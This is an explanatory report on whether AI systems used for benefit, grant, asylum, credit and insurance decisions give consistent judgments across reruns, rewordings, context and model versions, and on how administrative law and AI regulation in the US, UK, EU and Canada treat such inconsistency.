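# Consistency of AI judgment across time and phrasing as a regulatory requirement

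## What does it mean for an AI system to judge consistently?

An AI system judges consistently when it gives the same decision in cases that are alike in every respect the governing rule makes relevant. This has become a practical question because language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read a claim or an application and recommend or make a decision on it. Researchers have tried such models on insurance claims, on contracts and on ranking homeless people for help. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper, argues that AI could improve both accuracy and consistency where officials decide large numbers of cases, such as the millions of disability claims the US Social Security Administration handles each year. It adds that an agency could test and correct one central system more rigorously than it can a staff of human adjudicators.

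A hypothetical benefit rule requires claimants to report a change in their circumstances within 30 days, unless they have good cause for reporting late. Anna Novak went into hospital on day 10, came home on day 33 and reported on day 35. A person or an AI system now has to decide whether the hospital stay was good cause.

### From case file to decision

Ordinary benefits software would check the deadline with a line of code that subtracts one date from another and compares the result with 30. A language model contains no such line. Its developers trained it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it handles Novak's file the same way, by predicting the text of a decision.

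The agency supplies a prompt, a single text containing the instruction, the rule, perhaps some guidance, and the case file. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its model, Claude. The model can draw only on its training and the prompt, so a discharge letter that nobody included has no effect on the outcome.

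From the prompt the model computes a score for every token that might come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it as

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of token $i$, $N$ is the number of possible tokens and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. The program draws one token according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

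Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "accept" with a score of 2.0 and "refuse" with a score of 1.6. At a temperature of 1, "accept" has a probability of about 60 percent, and two runs on the same file will give different answers 48 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "accept" rises to 98 percent, and the two runs will differ less than 4 percent of the time. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program always takes the highest-scoring token.

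In practice, the decision usually depends on more than one random draw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reasoning systems as generating intermediate steps before giving a final answer. On one run, the steps might include the fact that Novak was still in hospital when the deadline passed; on another, they might include the fact that she could have phoned from the ward. The model computes the rest of its output from text that includes these steps, so the decision may be more or less settled before it generates "accept" or "refuse".

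Setting the temperature to zero only partly prevents inconsistent outputs. Anthropic warns in its glossary that identical inputs may produce different outputs even then, largely because of how providers process many customers' requests together. Some recent models do not offer the setting. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature from their requests whenever reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. A request that sets a temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

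Many systems also do more than answer once. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where a tool is anything the model can call on, such as a database search. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has set the steps in advance. An agent handling Novak's case might look up her hospital record, search the agency's guidance and write the decision letter. On another run, it might never open the hospital record. Schluntz and Zhang warn that errors can compound in such systems. Variation can also compound. If each of ten steps came out the same way 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole path would repeat only about 90 percent of the time.

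### Same text, same decision

Two runs of a model can differ in wording but agree in substance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which the company had a Qwen model respond 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

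Atil and colleagues measured this distinction. They ran multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero and counted separately how often all ten texts matched and how often all ten answers matched, so that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreement on the answer only. On a task about humorous misspellings of film and band names, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 95.2 percent of questions, but never the same text. On college mathematics the texts again never matched, and GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on only half the questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the results still show the problem with comparing texts character by character. Such a test would have failed GPT-4o equally on both tasks, although its inconsistency was serious only in college mathematics.

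So a tester has to define what counts as the decision before comparing answers. For Novak, it might be just "accept" or "refuse", or it might include the amount of her benefit and the date it changes. The choice can matter a lot. In the insurance tests of *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models correctly decided whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of claims, but got both that decision and the amount right in only 48 to 73 percent. Those figures measure correctness rather than consistency, but a system could similarly decide to pay every time and change the amount. It is harder to say whether the reasons should count as part of the decision. If one answer refuses Novak because it finds she was never in hospital, and another because it finds she could have telephoned, the decision is the same, but she would need quite different evidence to appeal.

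### Four kinds of consistency

A flip occurs when a system gives different decisions on two presentations of a case that should get the same decision. Novak's file can show four kinds of flip, one for each kind of consistency.

Repeat consistency means that a model makes the same decision when it is given the identical input again. If the system accepts Novak's hospital stay in the morning and refuses it in the afternoon, based on the same unchanged file, that is a repeat flip. Some evidence suggests that repeat flips are concentrated in close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judge models, which decide whether a text or an action meets a standard. One of them, Jev, returns a probability that the standard is met. In five identical runs on a set of chemistry answers, about 3 percent of its verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability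 was within 0.1 of 0.5. In a small check in the same study, OpenAI's Luna gave the same verdict when rerun on 71 of 82 judgments.

Paraphrase consistency means giving the same judgment when a case is reworded without changing its meaning. Suppose one caseworker types "The claimant was in hospital from day 10 to day 33 and reported the change on day 35." Another types "Reported day 35. In hospital days 10 to 33." If the system accepts the full sentence and refuses the note, the difference in style has changed its judgment.

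Context consistency means applying a rule the same way whatever other rules, cases or irrelevant details are in the prompt. A system lacks it if it accepts Novak's report when the prompt contains only the 30-day rule, but refuses the report after someone adds the agency's rule on fraud penalties, which has no bearing on her.

Version consistency means reaching the same decision after the model or the software around it is updated or replaced. A cautious agency can ask for a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model, instead of a name that the vendor may reassign to a newer version. Even researchers do not always do this. The main tests of Jev used the name "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered. But snapshots expire. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended moving to Claude Sonnet 5.5.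 An agency that had accepted Novak's report in November might refuse her neighbor's identical one in December solely because it had to change models. Some version flips are welcome, since the old decision may have been wrong.

These kinds of consistency are easier to define separately than to observe separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, gave ten models a contract and a statement about it, and asked whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. A small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, changed nine of its 90 answers when other statements were visible beside the one in question. The nine changes involved only six statements, and on all six the model also changed its answer at some point when the researchers repeated an unchanged request, so the changes may reflect variation between runs rather than a failure of context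 consistency. A different answer after a rewording or an added rule is therefore weak evidence that the change to the request caused it, unless researchers have also rerun the original.

### Which cases are equivalent

All of this assumes that the two presentations should get the same decision, which no measurement can establish. Changing Anna Novak's name to Grace Okafor leaves the case equivalent, because the reporting rule does not depend on names. (A name would matter under a rule for checking identity documents.) But if her hospital stay is shorter, so that she goes in on day 10 and comes home on day 12, she has been at home for 18 days when the deadline passes. A system that accepted her first report and refuses this one has probably not flipped, and may have applied the rule correctly.

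Whether a stay that ended on day 31 is equivalent to one that ended on day 33 depends on what "good cause" means. The two are equivalent if it means that the claimant could not have reported by day 30, but if it means that she reported as soon as she reasonably could, the extra two days at home in the day-31 case may count against her. A lawyer has to interpret the rule before anyone can count flips.

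Researchers who study paraphrase usually apply a linguistic test instead, checking whether two wordings mean the same thing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model reword factual and mathematical questions and threw out rewordings too close to the original. A language model then checked that each version asked for the same information, and a second program checked that each version implied the other. Human reviewers judged whether the two questions in about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing" and reached 92 to 98 percent agreement, depending on the dataset. These checks are careful, but a few apparent flips may still reflect real differences of meaning.

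In legal decisions, a test of whether two descriptions mean the same thing can miss both differences and equivalences that matter in law. "In hospital" and "admitted to hospital" mean nearly the same thing in conversation, but not under guidance that counts only overnight admissions. Novak's and Okafor's files are legally equivalent, but no test of meaning would call them paraphrases, because they describe different people, perhaps in different hospitals.

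Consistency is useful only if the system also changes its decision when a relevant fact changes. *InsClaimBench* found that models that were accurate on individual judgments could still become less reliable when the facts of a claim changed and the decision had to change too. Missing facts cause a different problem. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that language models ranked homelessness cases inconsistently when the files gave no explicit information about risk. If a file says only "late because of hospital," the model has to guess how long the stay was, and it may guess differently each time.

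### Consistency, accuracy and fairness

A system that refuses every late report is consistent from run to run, but it wrongly refuses everyone who had good cause for being late. The table compares it with three other imaginary systems.

| System | Same file, run again | Correct under the rule? | Fair between claimants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every late report | Same decision | Wrong whenever there was good cause | Ignores names, but hits people who are often in hospital |
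| Tosses a coin | Changes half the time | Right half the time | Favors no group, but identical claimants get opposite results |
| Accepts hospital stays only from people with familiar names | Same decision | Wrong for everyone else with good cause | No |
| Applies the rule correctly | Same decision | Yes | As fair as the rule is |

When there are two possible decisions and only one is right, a file that gets different decisions in two runs must have been decided wrongly once. If 10 percent of files flip this way, at least 5 percent of all the decisions in those runs were wrong. Flips are therefore useful evidence of error when nobody has an answer key. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. Zhang and colleagues put 30 questions to each model twelve times, varying the surrounding context. Jev and GPT-6 Astra each gave the same answer every time on 28 questions, but five of Jev's consistent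 answers and six of Astra's were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on only 25 questions, and one of those answers was wrong.

An average score can hide changes in individual answers. Qwen-3.5-4B changed nine answers but still scored 68 out of 90, because it corrected four mistakes, made four new ones, and replaced one wrong label with another. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, where rewording typically changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points, while up to 23 percent of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse.

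"Good cause" may not always have one right answer. Two sensible officials could disagree about a ten-day stay without either being mistaken. A flip in such a case doesn't prove error, but Novak still has a complaint if Okafor got the better decision on the same facts. Consistency matters here for its own sake, as a matter of equal treatment.

Consistency across rewording does not guarantee equal treatment, though. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models on ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas and on ten further dilemmas, each in three versions that differed only in demographic details. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same verdict on all ten reworded pairs, but its verdicts differed within three of the ten demographic sets. With reasoning on, it was consistent on nine of the ten reworded pairs and inconsistent on one of the ten demographic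 sets. Ten cases are very few, and the change on rewording comes from a single verdict. Still, a model can evidently pass a paraphrase test while changing its verdict based on who the person is. The paper cautions that the demographic count measures only inconsistency, not whether the harsher verdict goes to a marginalized group or to the majority.

Some researchers make consistency a condition for calling a model biased at all. "You can't really declare that a large language model is biased" if its answers shift with rephrasing or translation, Jared Moore told Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024). On controversial topics, Moore prefers models that represent a range of views to models that are perfectly consistent. The condition is reasonable if bias means holding a settled opinion, but it does not carry over to benefit decisions, where bias means error in one direction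 and noise means unwanted variation between decisions that should be the same. A system can have both. If it refuses claimants named Okafor on 60 percent of runs and claimants named Novak on 40 percent, with otherwise identical files, no claimant can predict her own result, and those named Okafor are still worse off.

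## Must public authorities treat like cases alike?

Public authorities must generally treat like cases alike unless they can give a good enough reason not to. Countries differ on what reason is good enough, and on whether unequal treatment is unlawful in itself or only evidence of another error.

### The United States

American courts draw the duty to treat like cases alike from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a recent case unrelated to AI, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the Department of Transportation on August 20, 2026. As Judge Branch recounts in *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2026), the department had approved a joint venture in 2016 that let Delta and Aeroméxico coordinate flights and share revenue between the US and Mexico. It withdrew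 the approval in 2025, mainly because of how the Mexican government was running Mexico City's main airport, where it had taken take-off and landing slots from US airlines and ordered cargo-only carriers to leave.

The court vacated the withdrawal on two grounds, the first being that the department had changed its method without adequately explaining why. In 2016 it had studied the whole US-Mexico market, including all 1,687 city pairs. In 2025 it studied none of those pairs and relied on conditions at one airport, which had 21 percent of the flights. It had never before decided on such a narrow basis.

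The second ground was unequal treatment. The department said it could approve a joint venture only if the foreign government complied with an "open skies" agreement, which removes limits on routes and capacity. But it had approved two ventures between American and Japanese airlines at Tokyo's Haneda airport, which the agreement with Japan did not fully cover. The department replied that Japan had cooperated with the US and Mexico had not. Branch thought this might show that the two countries were different, but that the department had not explained why open skies was a necessary condition in one case and not in the other.

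This kind of review is deferential, so the judges asked whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether they would have made it themselves. An agency can depart from its own precedent if it explains why. Branch's example is the Federal Communications Commission, which once admitted that it was breaking new ground by punishing broadcasters for isolated expletives, and justified the change partly by noting that new technology made them easier to bleep out. Presumably the Department of Transportation could also lawfully end the Delta venture if it did the analysis and explained itself properly.

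Judge Rosenbaum agreed with the result, but only on the second ground. Rosenbaum argued that the department knows nothing about how a new venture will work when it considers approving one, but has its earlier analysis and years of monitoring when it withdraws an approval. Approvals and withdrawals are therefore not like cases, on this view, and a narrower study may be enough for a withdrawal. Judges with the full record can disagree about which cases are equivalent, and a claimant like Anna Novak would face the same argument about whose hospital stay resembles hers.

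Another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, may demand less. According to the petition quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *United States Automobile Association v. PNC Bank N.A*, that court makes an agency explain conflicting results only when both the parties and the issues are identical. The insurer USAA complained that the same agency had upheld two of its patents against one bank's challenge, then invalidated them on substantively the same challenge from another bank. USAA asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an agency must justify different results on similar facts when the parties differ. The Court declined to hear the case on October 6, 2025. That refusal does not endorse the Federal Circuit's approach, and the description of the approach comes from the side that lost. If that description is accurate, though, Grace Okafor's file would do little to help Novak under this approach, because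 Okafor is a different party.

### Britain, the European Union and Germany

The UK Supreme Court has answered this question somewhat differently in two cases. In *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015), an Indian student applying to extend his stay had to show that he had held enough money for 28 consecutive days. His bank statement covered only 22. Officials refused his application without asking for evidence of the missing days, although caseworkers had an internal instruction to ask for missing evidence in cases like his. The court ruled the refusal unlawful because an authority must follow its own policy unless it has a good reason not to. It did not matter that Mandalia had never heard of the instruction.

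The other decision, *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), concerned fines for tobacco pricing. Several companies had settled with the competition regulator, which had assured one of them, TM Retail, that it would benefit if anyone else appealed successfully. When others appealed and won, the regulator repaid TM Retail but refused to repay Gallaher and Somerfield, which had also settled but had received no such assurance. The Supreme Court sided with the regulator. Lord Carnwath wrote that equal treatment is not a distinct principle of English administrative law. Unequal treatment can help to show that a decision was irrational, but the assurance to TM Retail had been a mistake, and the regulator had rational grounds for not repeating it at public expense.

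The two rulings are compatible because Mandalia compared his treatment with a written policy, whereas Gallaher compared its treatment with another company's. A British claimant is therefore in a much better position if she can show that the authority broke its own policy than if she can only show that it treated someone else better.

EU law treats equality as a principle in its own right. The Court of Justice has long held that authorities must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, unless they have an objective justification. The principle binds the EU's institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), the court held that the European Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines, and cannot depart from them in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal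 treatment.

German courts reach a similar result through the constitutional guarantee of equality before the law, under the doctrine of *Selbstbindung der Verwaltung* (self-binding of the administration). If a benefits office has discretion over late reports and has regularly excused people who spent three weeks in hospital, it must excuse the next such claimant too unless her case really differs. The office may change its practice for good reasons, but the change must apply to everyone from then on. Written guidelines can be evidence of the practice. Neither German nor EU law lets a claimant demand an unlawful favor because somebody else received one.

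The German doctrine assumes that the authority has a practice. If a language model excuses three-week stays about half the time, the office arguably has none, so the doctrine helps claimants less the more erratically the model behaves. A claimant could still argue that the decision was arbitrary, which the same constitutional guarantee forbids. This problem may be rare with full automation, because German administrative procedure law allows fully automated decisions only where legislation permits them and the authority has no discretion. It would be more likely where officials accept a model's recommendations.

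### Is there a reason for a flip?

Suppose an American agency's model refuses Novak and accepts Okafor on identical facts. In *Delta*, the court looked for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". No such connection could explain the different outcomes here, because the facts are the same. If the difference came from a random draw between two possible tokens, an honest explanation would have to attribute it to chance.

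The agency has a serious defense, because the law already tolerates some inconsistency from people. Carnwath himself said in *Mukarkar* (2006), an immigration case, that different tribunals may reach different conclusions on the same facts without either making an error of law. The agency can argue that the model should not be held to a higher standard if a reasonable official could have reached either of its answers and each comes with a coherent letter.

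The answer depends on why courts tolerate variation between human officials. One reason is that no agency can make hundreds of officials think alike. That excuse is weaker for an agency that uses a single AI system, because it can run a difficult file several times and send it to a person if the answers differ. Another reason is that someone has at least weighed each claimant's case. One run of a model may also count as weighing, but the letter it produces is poor evidence of that. Suppose one run produces a persuasive letter refusing Novak and the next produces an equally persuasive letter accepting her. Either letter would look adequate to a court that saw it alone, and neither would include the reason the outcomes differed.

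When a rewording changes the decision, the agency would have to argue that a caseworker's writing style was relevant to good cause, and that argument would have no chance. A flip caused by a new model version is more like an ordinary change of policy. An agency could explain, much as the Communications Commission did, that its old model wrongly refused people who were in hospital when the deadline passed, that it tested a new one on such cases, and that it switched for that reason. An agency that just accepted the vendor's upgrade could not give a similar explanation, because it would not know which decisions had changed.

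*Delta*, *Mandalia* and *Gallaher* do not settle any of this, since none of them involved a model.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

However, an American court has ruled on a mass decision in which a language model did much of the sorting. In April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients lost National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million in total. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon's ruling of May 7, 2026 permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations.

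Two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, chose the grants. NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, wanted to find more DEI-related grants among those the staff had marked "N/A". Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted to being unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

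ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for a museum of ornamental metalwork, and for recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. McMahon found no evidence that anyone had meaningfully reviewed whether such answers made sense, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. The NEH's acting chair asked DOGE to spare some grants, but DOGE refused and sent the termination letters under the chair's name.

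McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment, because DOGE had chosen which grants to terminate based on the viewpoints it associated with them and their connection with the Biden administration. They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had also used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose them. And DOGE had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants.

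McMahon did not hold that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious. The plaintiffs had made that claim, but recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether a district court could hear it in a dispute over grant money, and winning it would have given them no further relief. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), the lead plaintiff's announcement, reports victory "on all counts", so readers could easily think this claim succeeded too.

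The court also did not test whether ChatGPT was consistent, such as whether a second run or a reworded description would have saved the metalwork museum's grant. Under questioning, the acting chair could not explain why DOGE had kept a grant for new entries in an online encyclopedia of Virginia while ending others that related to inclusiveness. McMahon used this to show that the chair had not really made the decisions. In a different lawsuit, the same testimony might have led to an argument that like cases were treated unequally.

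The ruling's treatment of responsibility may be its most useful part for future cases about flips. The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the two could not be treated as separate actors for constitutional purposes. By the same logic, an agency could hardly blame the model for the refusal Novak received.

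### The Home Office asylum tools

The British government gives its models a less direct role in decisions. The Home Office, the interior ministry, decides asylum claims. It uses one tool to summarize claimants' interviews and another to search its policy on their countries of origin. On October 12, 2026, Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, published the results of a six-month investigation, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. According to the group, both tools run on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and play a part in every asylum decision. Claimants do not learn that AI has summarized their case. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompts and has no plans for an independent audit.

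A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers decide asylum claims, that the AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy, and that the department monitors performance and will publish new evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays this statement and adds that the borders inspector is considering an investigation. Alex Norris (2026), the minister at the time, went further in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, saying that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim.

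A summary can still change the outcome. Suppose a woman describes two arrests in her interview, and one run of the tool mentions both while another mentions only the first. A caseworker who relies on the second summary may find her account of persecution weaker. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document, which would limit the damage. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, doubts that they read as closely as before. In the pilot, caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and Illingworth argues that they can save this time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is plausible but not proven, since a good summary might help someone read the whole transcript faster.

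The available figures measure the quality of the summaries rather than their consistency. Illingworth reports that Home Office specialists have checked 203 summaries since the tool's full rollout in April 2026. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed; the outcomes of the other 19 are unexplained. Open Rights Group says 0.3 percent of summaries were checked between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed the total number of summaries, but Illingworth estimates it at roughly 70,000 from the monthly caseload, which gives about the same share.

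The 45 failures are 22 percent of the summaries checked. In its pilot, the department removed 9 percent of summaries for errors or missing information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because specialists now fail a summary if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores low on "consistency", meaning agreement with the facts in the transcript. Neither test would show if the tool mentioned the second arrest on one run and omitted it on the next.

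Open Rights Group points out that Microsoft, which hosts the model, regularly updates and replaces versions, so the tool's behavior could also change without the Home Office knowing. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that three barristers commissioned by the group have advised that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. Their opinion was written for a campaigning client and does not have the force of a court judgment.

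### How could a claimant prove a flip?

A claimant first has to find out that a model was involved. The NEH plaintiffs had lawyers, the backing of national organizations and more than a thousand similar terminations to point to, yet the government first gave the court 27 documents that did not mention AI. The use of ChatGPT emerged only after the judge ordered a fuller record, which added about 3,700 documents. Under English public law, authorities should be candid with the court once a case is under way, but an asylum seeker who has never heard of the summary tool may not know that she has anything to challenge.

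If Novak does find out, the obvious evidence would be another claimant's case, but benefit files are confidential, whereas Delta could cite the Haneda approvals because the department publishes its orders. Novak would need to come across Okafor's case by luck, or persuade a court to make the agency disclose similar files, and then argue that the cases were alike. Even a perfect match could fail, because the agency might reply that Okafor's acceptance was the mistake, and under *Gallaher* and its European counterparts it would not normally have to repeat a mistake.

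She could instead ask for her own file to be run again, which would avoid the argument about equivalence. She would need the exact prompt, the guidance attached to it, the settings and the same model snapshot, which the vendor may have retired. She would also need enough runs. If 80 percent of runs produce a refusal, a single rerun has a 20 percent chance of producing an acceptance, while ten reruns have about an 89 percent chance of producing at least one. But her case would be far stronger with eight acceptances out of ten than with two, because with two the agency will say that she got the system's usual answer.

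Winning might not help her much, either. A court that finds a decision unlawful often sends it back to the agency instead of granting the benefit. Unless the agency changes its process, the same model may decide her claim again, with the same odds.

Her best argument is probably the one Mandalia had, that the agency did not follow its own guidance. If the guidance tells decision-makers to accept any hospital stay that covers the deadline, she can show that the refusal broke it using only the guidance and her discharge letter. She does not need Okafor's file or a rerun of the model, and it makes no difference whether a person or a model made the decision. But if the guidance requires only "good cause", there is no clear rule to hold the agency to, and a model is also most likely to give inconsistent answers in those cases.

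## What do AI laws and sector rules say about stable decisions?

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to perform consistently, but a system could meet that requirement and still accept Anna Novak's late report on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. Most other rules written for AI concern how an organization manages its models. Rules on how one person is treated compared with another are mostly older and come from insurance and discrimination law. Unlike the administrative-law duties, these rules bind private companies.

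### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that decide who gets public benefits, assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, screen job applicants or help authorities examine asylum claims. If Novak's agency were in the EU, its model would almost certainly be high-risk.

The official text of the stability rule, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The duty concerns these three aspects of performance and does not mention the decision in any particular case. It falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, which must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for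 use.

Suppose a provider declares that its benefits system is 90 percent accurate. It tests the system on 1,000 claims in January and on the same claims in June, after an update, and the system decides 900 correctly each time. If it gets the same 100 claims wrong in both months, no decision has changed. If the June mistakes fall on 100 different claims, 200 decisions have changed, and the accuracy figure is still 90 percent. When the only possible decisions are "accept" and "refuse" and accuracy in both tests is $a$ (at least one half), the largest share of cases that can flip is

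$$f_{\max}=2(1-a)$$

If a system is 99 percent accurate on each of two tests of the same cases, at most 2 percent of its decisions can change between them. A strict accuracy requirement would therefore limit such changes indirectly, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure.

The same problem can arise without an update. One system might always get the same 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, while another has a 10 percent chance of error on each claim in every run. Both are 90 percent accurate on average. The first never changes its decisions, but two runs of the second will disagree on about 18 percent of claims. A provider that reports only accuracy would describe the two systems identically.

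Novak's lawyer might have a stronger argument under Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" inside the system or in its environment, particularly those that come from its interaction with people. A caseworker who types a file in note form is interacting with the system, so a refusal that depends on the note form is arguably one of these inconsistencies.

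I expect a provider to reply that "resilient" means able to keep working when something goes wrong. The paragraph's examples of how to achieve robustness, backup and fail-safe plans, support that reading, and "as possible" gives the provider a further defense. The European Commission's *Recital 74* helps the lawyer a little, because it provides that high-risk systems "should perform consistently throughout their lifecycle" without limiting this to particular respects. But recitals only help courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty by themselves. No court can settle the point soon, because Article 15 does not apply yet.

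A provider could voluntarily close the gap by declaring a flip rate alongside its accuracy. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods, which could include measures of flips. Technical standards may eventually include them too.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed all of these requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, have until August 2, 2028. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the same two dates for that article. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one reason for the changes was that the technical standards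 were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### Banking supervision

For fifteen years, the main American guidance on banks' models was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

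Oddly, the guidance does not cover a language model that might answer differently if it read the same credit application tomorrow, but it can cover a traditional scorecard that always gives the same score for the same data. Such a scorecard adds up points for income, debts and payment history. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls on tools that the guidance does not cover.

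SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance describes good validation as checking whether a model performs as expected, partly by comparing its outputs with later outcomes, such as a credit model's predicted defaults with actual ones. This comparison can miss flips for the same reason as the accuracy figures under Article 15. If a bank lends to one of two equally risky applicants and refuses the other, its default figures will look much the same whichever one it chose.

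The agencies promised to look at generative AI separately. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Pape (2026) writes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had nonetheless begun to raise AI during routine bank examinations.

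On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners to use in reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", which the agency called artificial intelligence until a presidential order changed the term. The framework covers credit decisions and is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) mentions consistency as a possible benefit, saying these systems could help banks serve customers "faster and more consistently".

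The framework does not require banks to achieve that benefit. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements. Banks may adapt their model management to a system's "non-determinism" and set monitoring thresholds that reflect its "expected variability". The OCC accepts that outputs will vary and leaves banks to decide how much variation is too much. Its suggestion that banks monitor rare, seriously harmful events as well as average performance is more promising, because an average may not reveal flips. An examiner reviewing that monitoring could reasonably ask a bank for its flip rate, but the framework does not require the bank to have one.

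Canada has taken a broader approach. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on May 1, 2027, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. A Toronto bank that uses a language model to assess loans will have to include it in its model inventory, rate its risk, and validate and monitor it in line with that rating, while a New York bank could leave the same system outside its SR 26-2 program. But E-23 is also a governance rule, which covers how institutions manage model risk and sets no maximum flip rate.

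### Insurance

American insurance law comes much closer to requiring that similar cases get similar decisions. State laws, many based on a model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), prohibit unfair discrimination between people of the same class who present essentially the same risk. The scope of these laws varies by state and type of insurance. Health insurance rules typically cover benefits and policy terms as well as premiums, while home and car insurance rules focus more on rates.

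Proving "discrimination" under these laws doesn't require showing that the insurer treated people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Suppose two neighbors have houses of the same age and construction, the same roof and the same claims history. An insurer's language model quotes one of them $1,400 and the other $1,700 because their agents described the houses in different words. No difference in expected losses or costs could justify the extra $300, so it may be unlawful under the usual wording of these laws, even if the higher price was pure chance.

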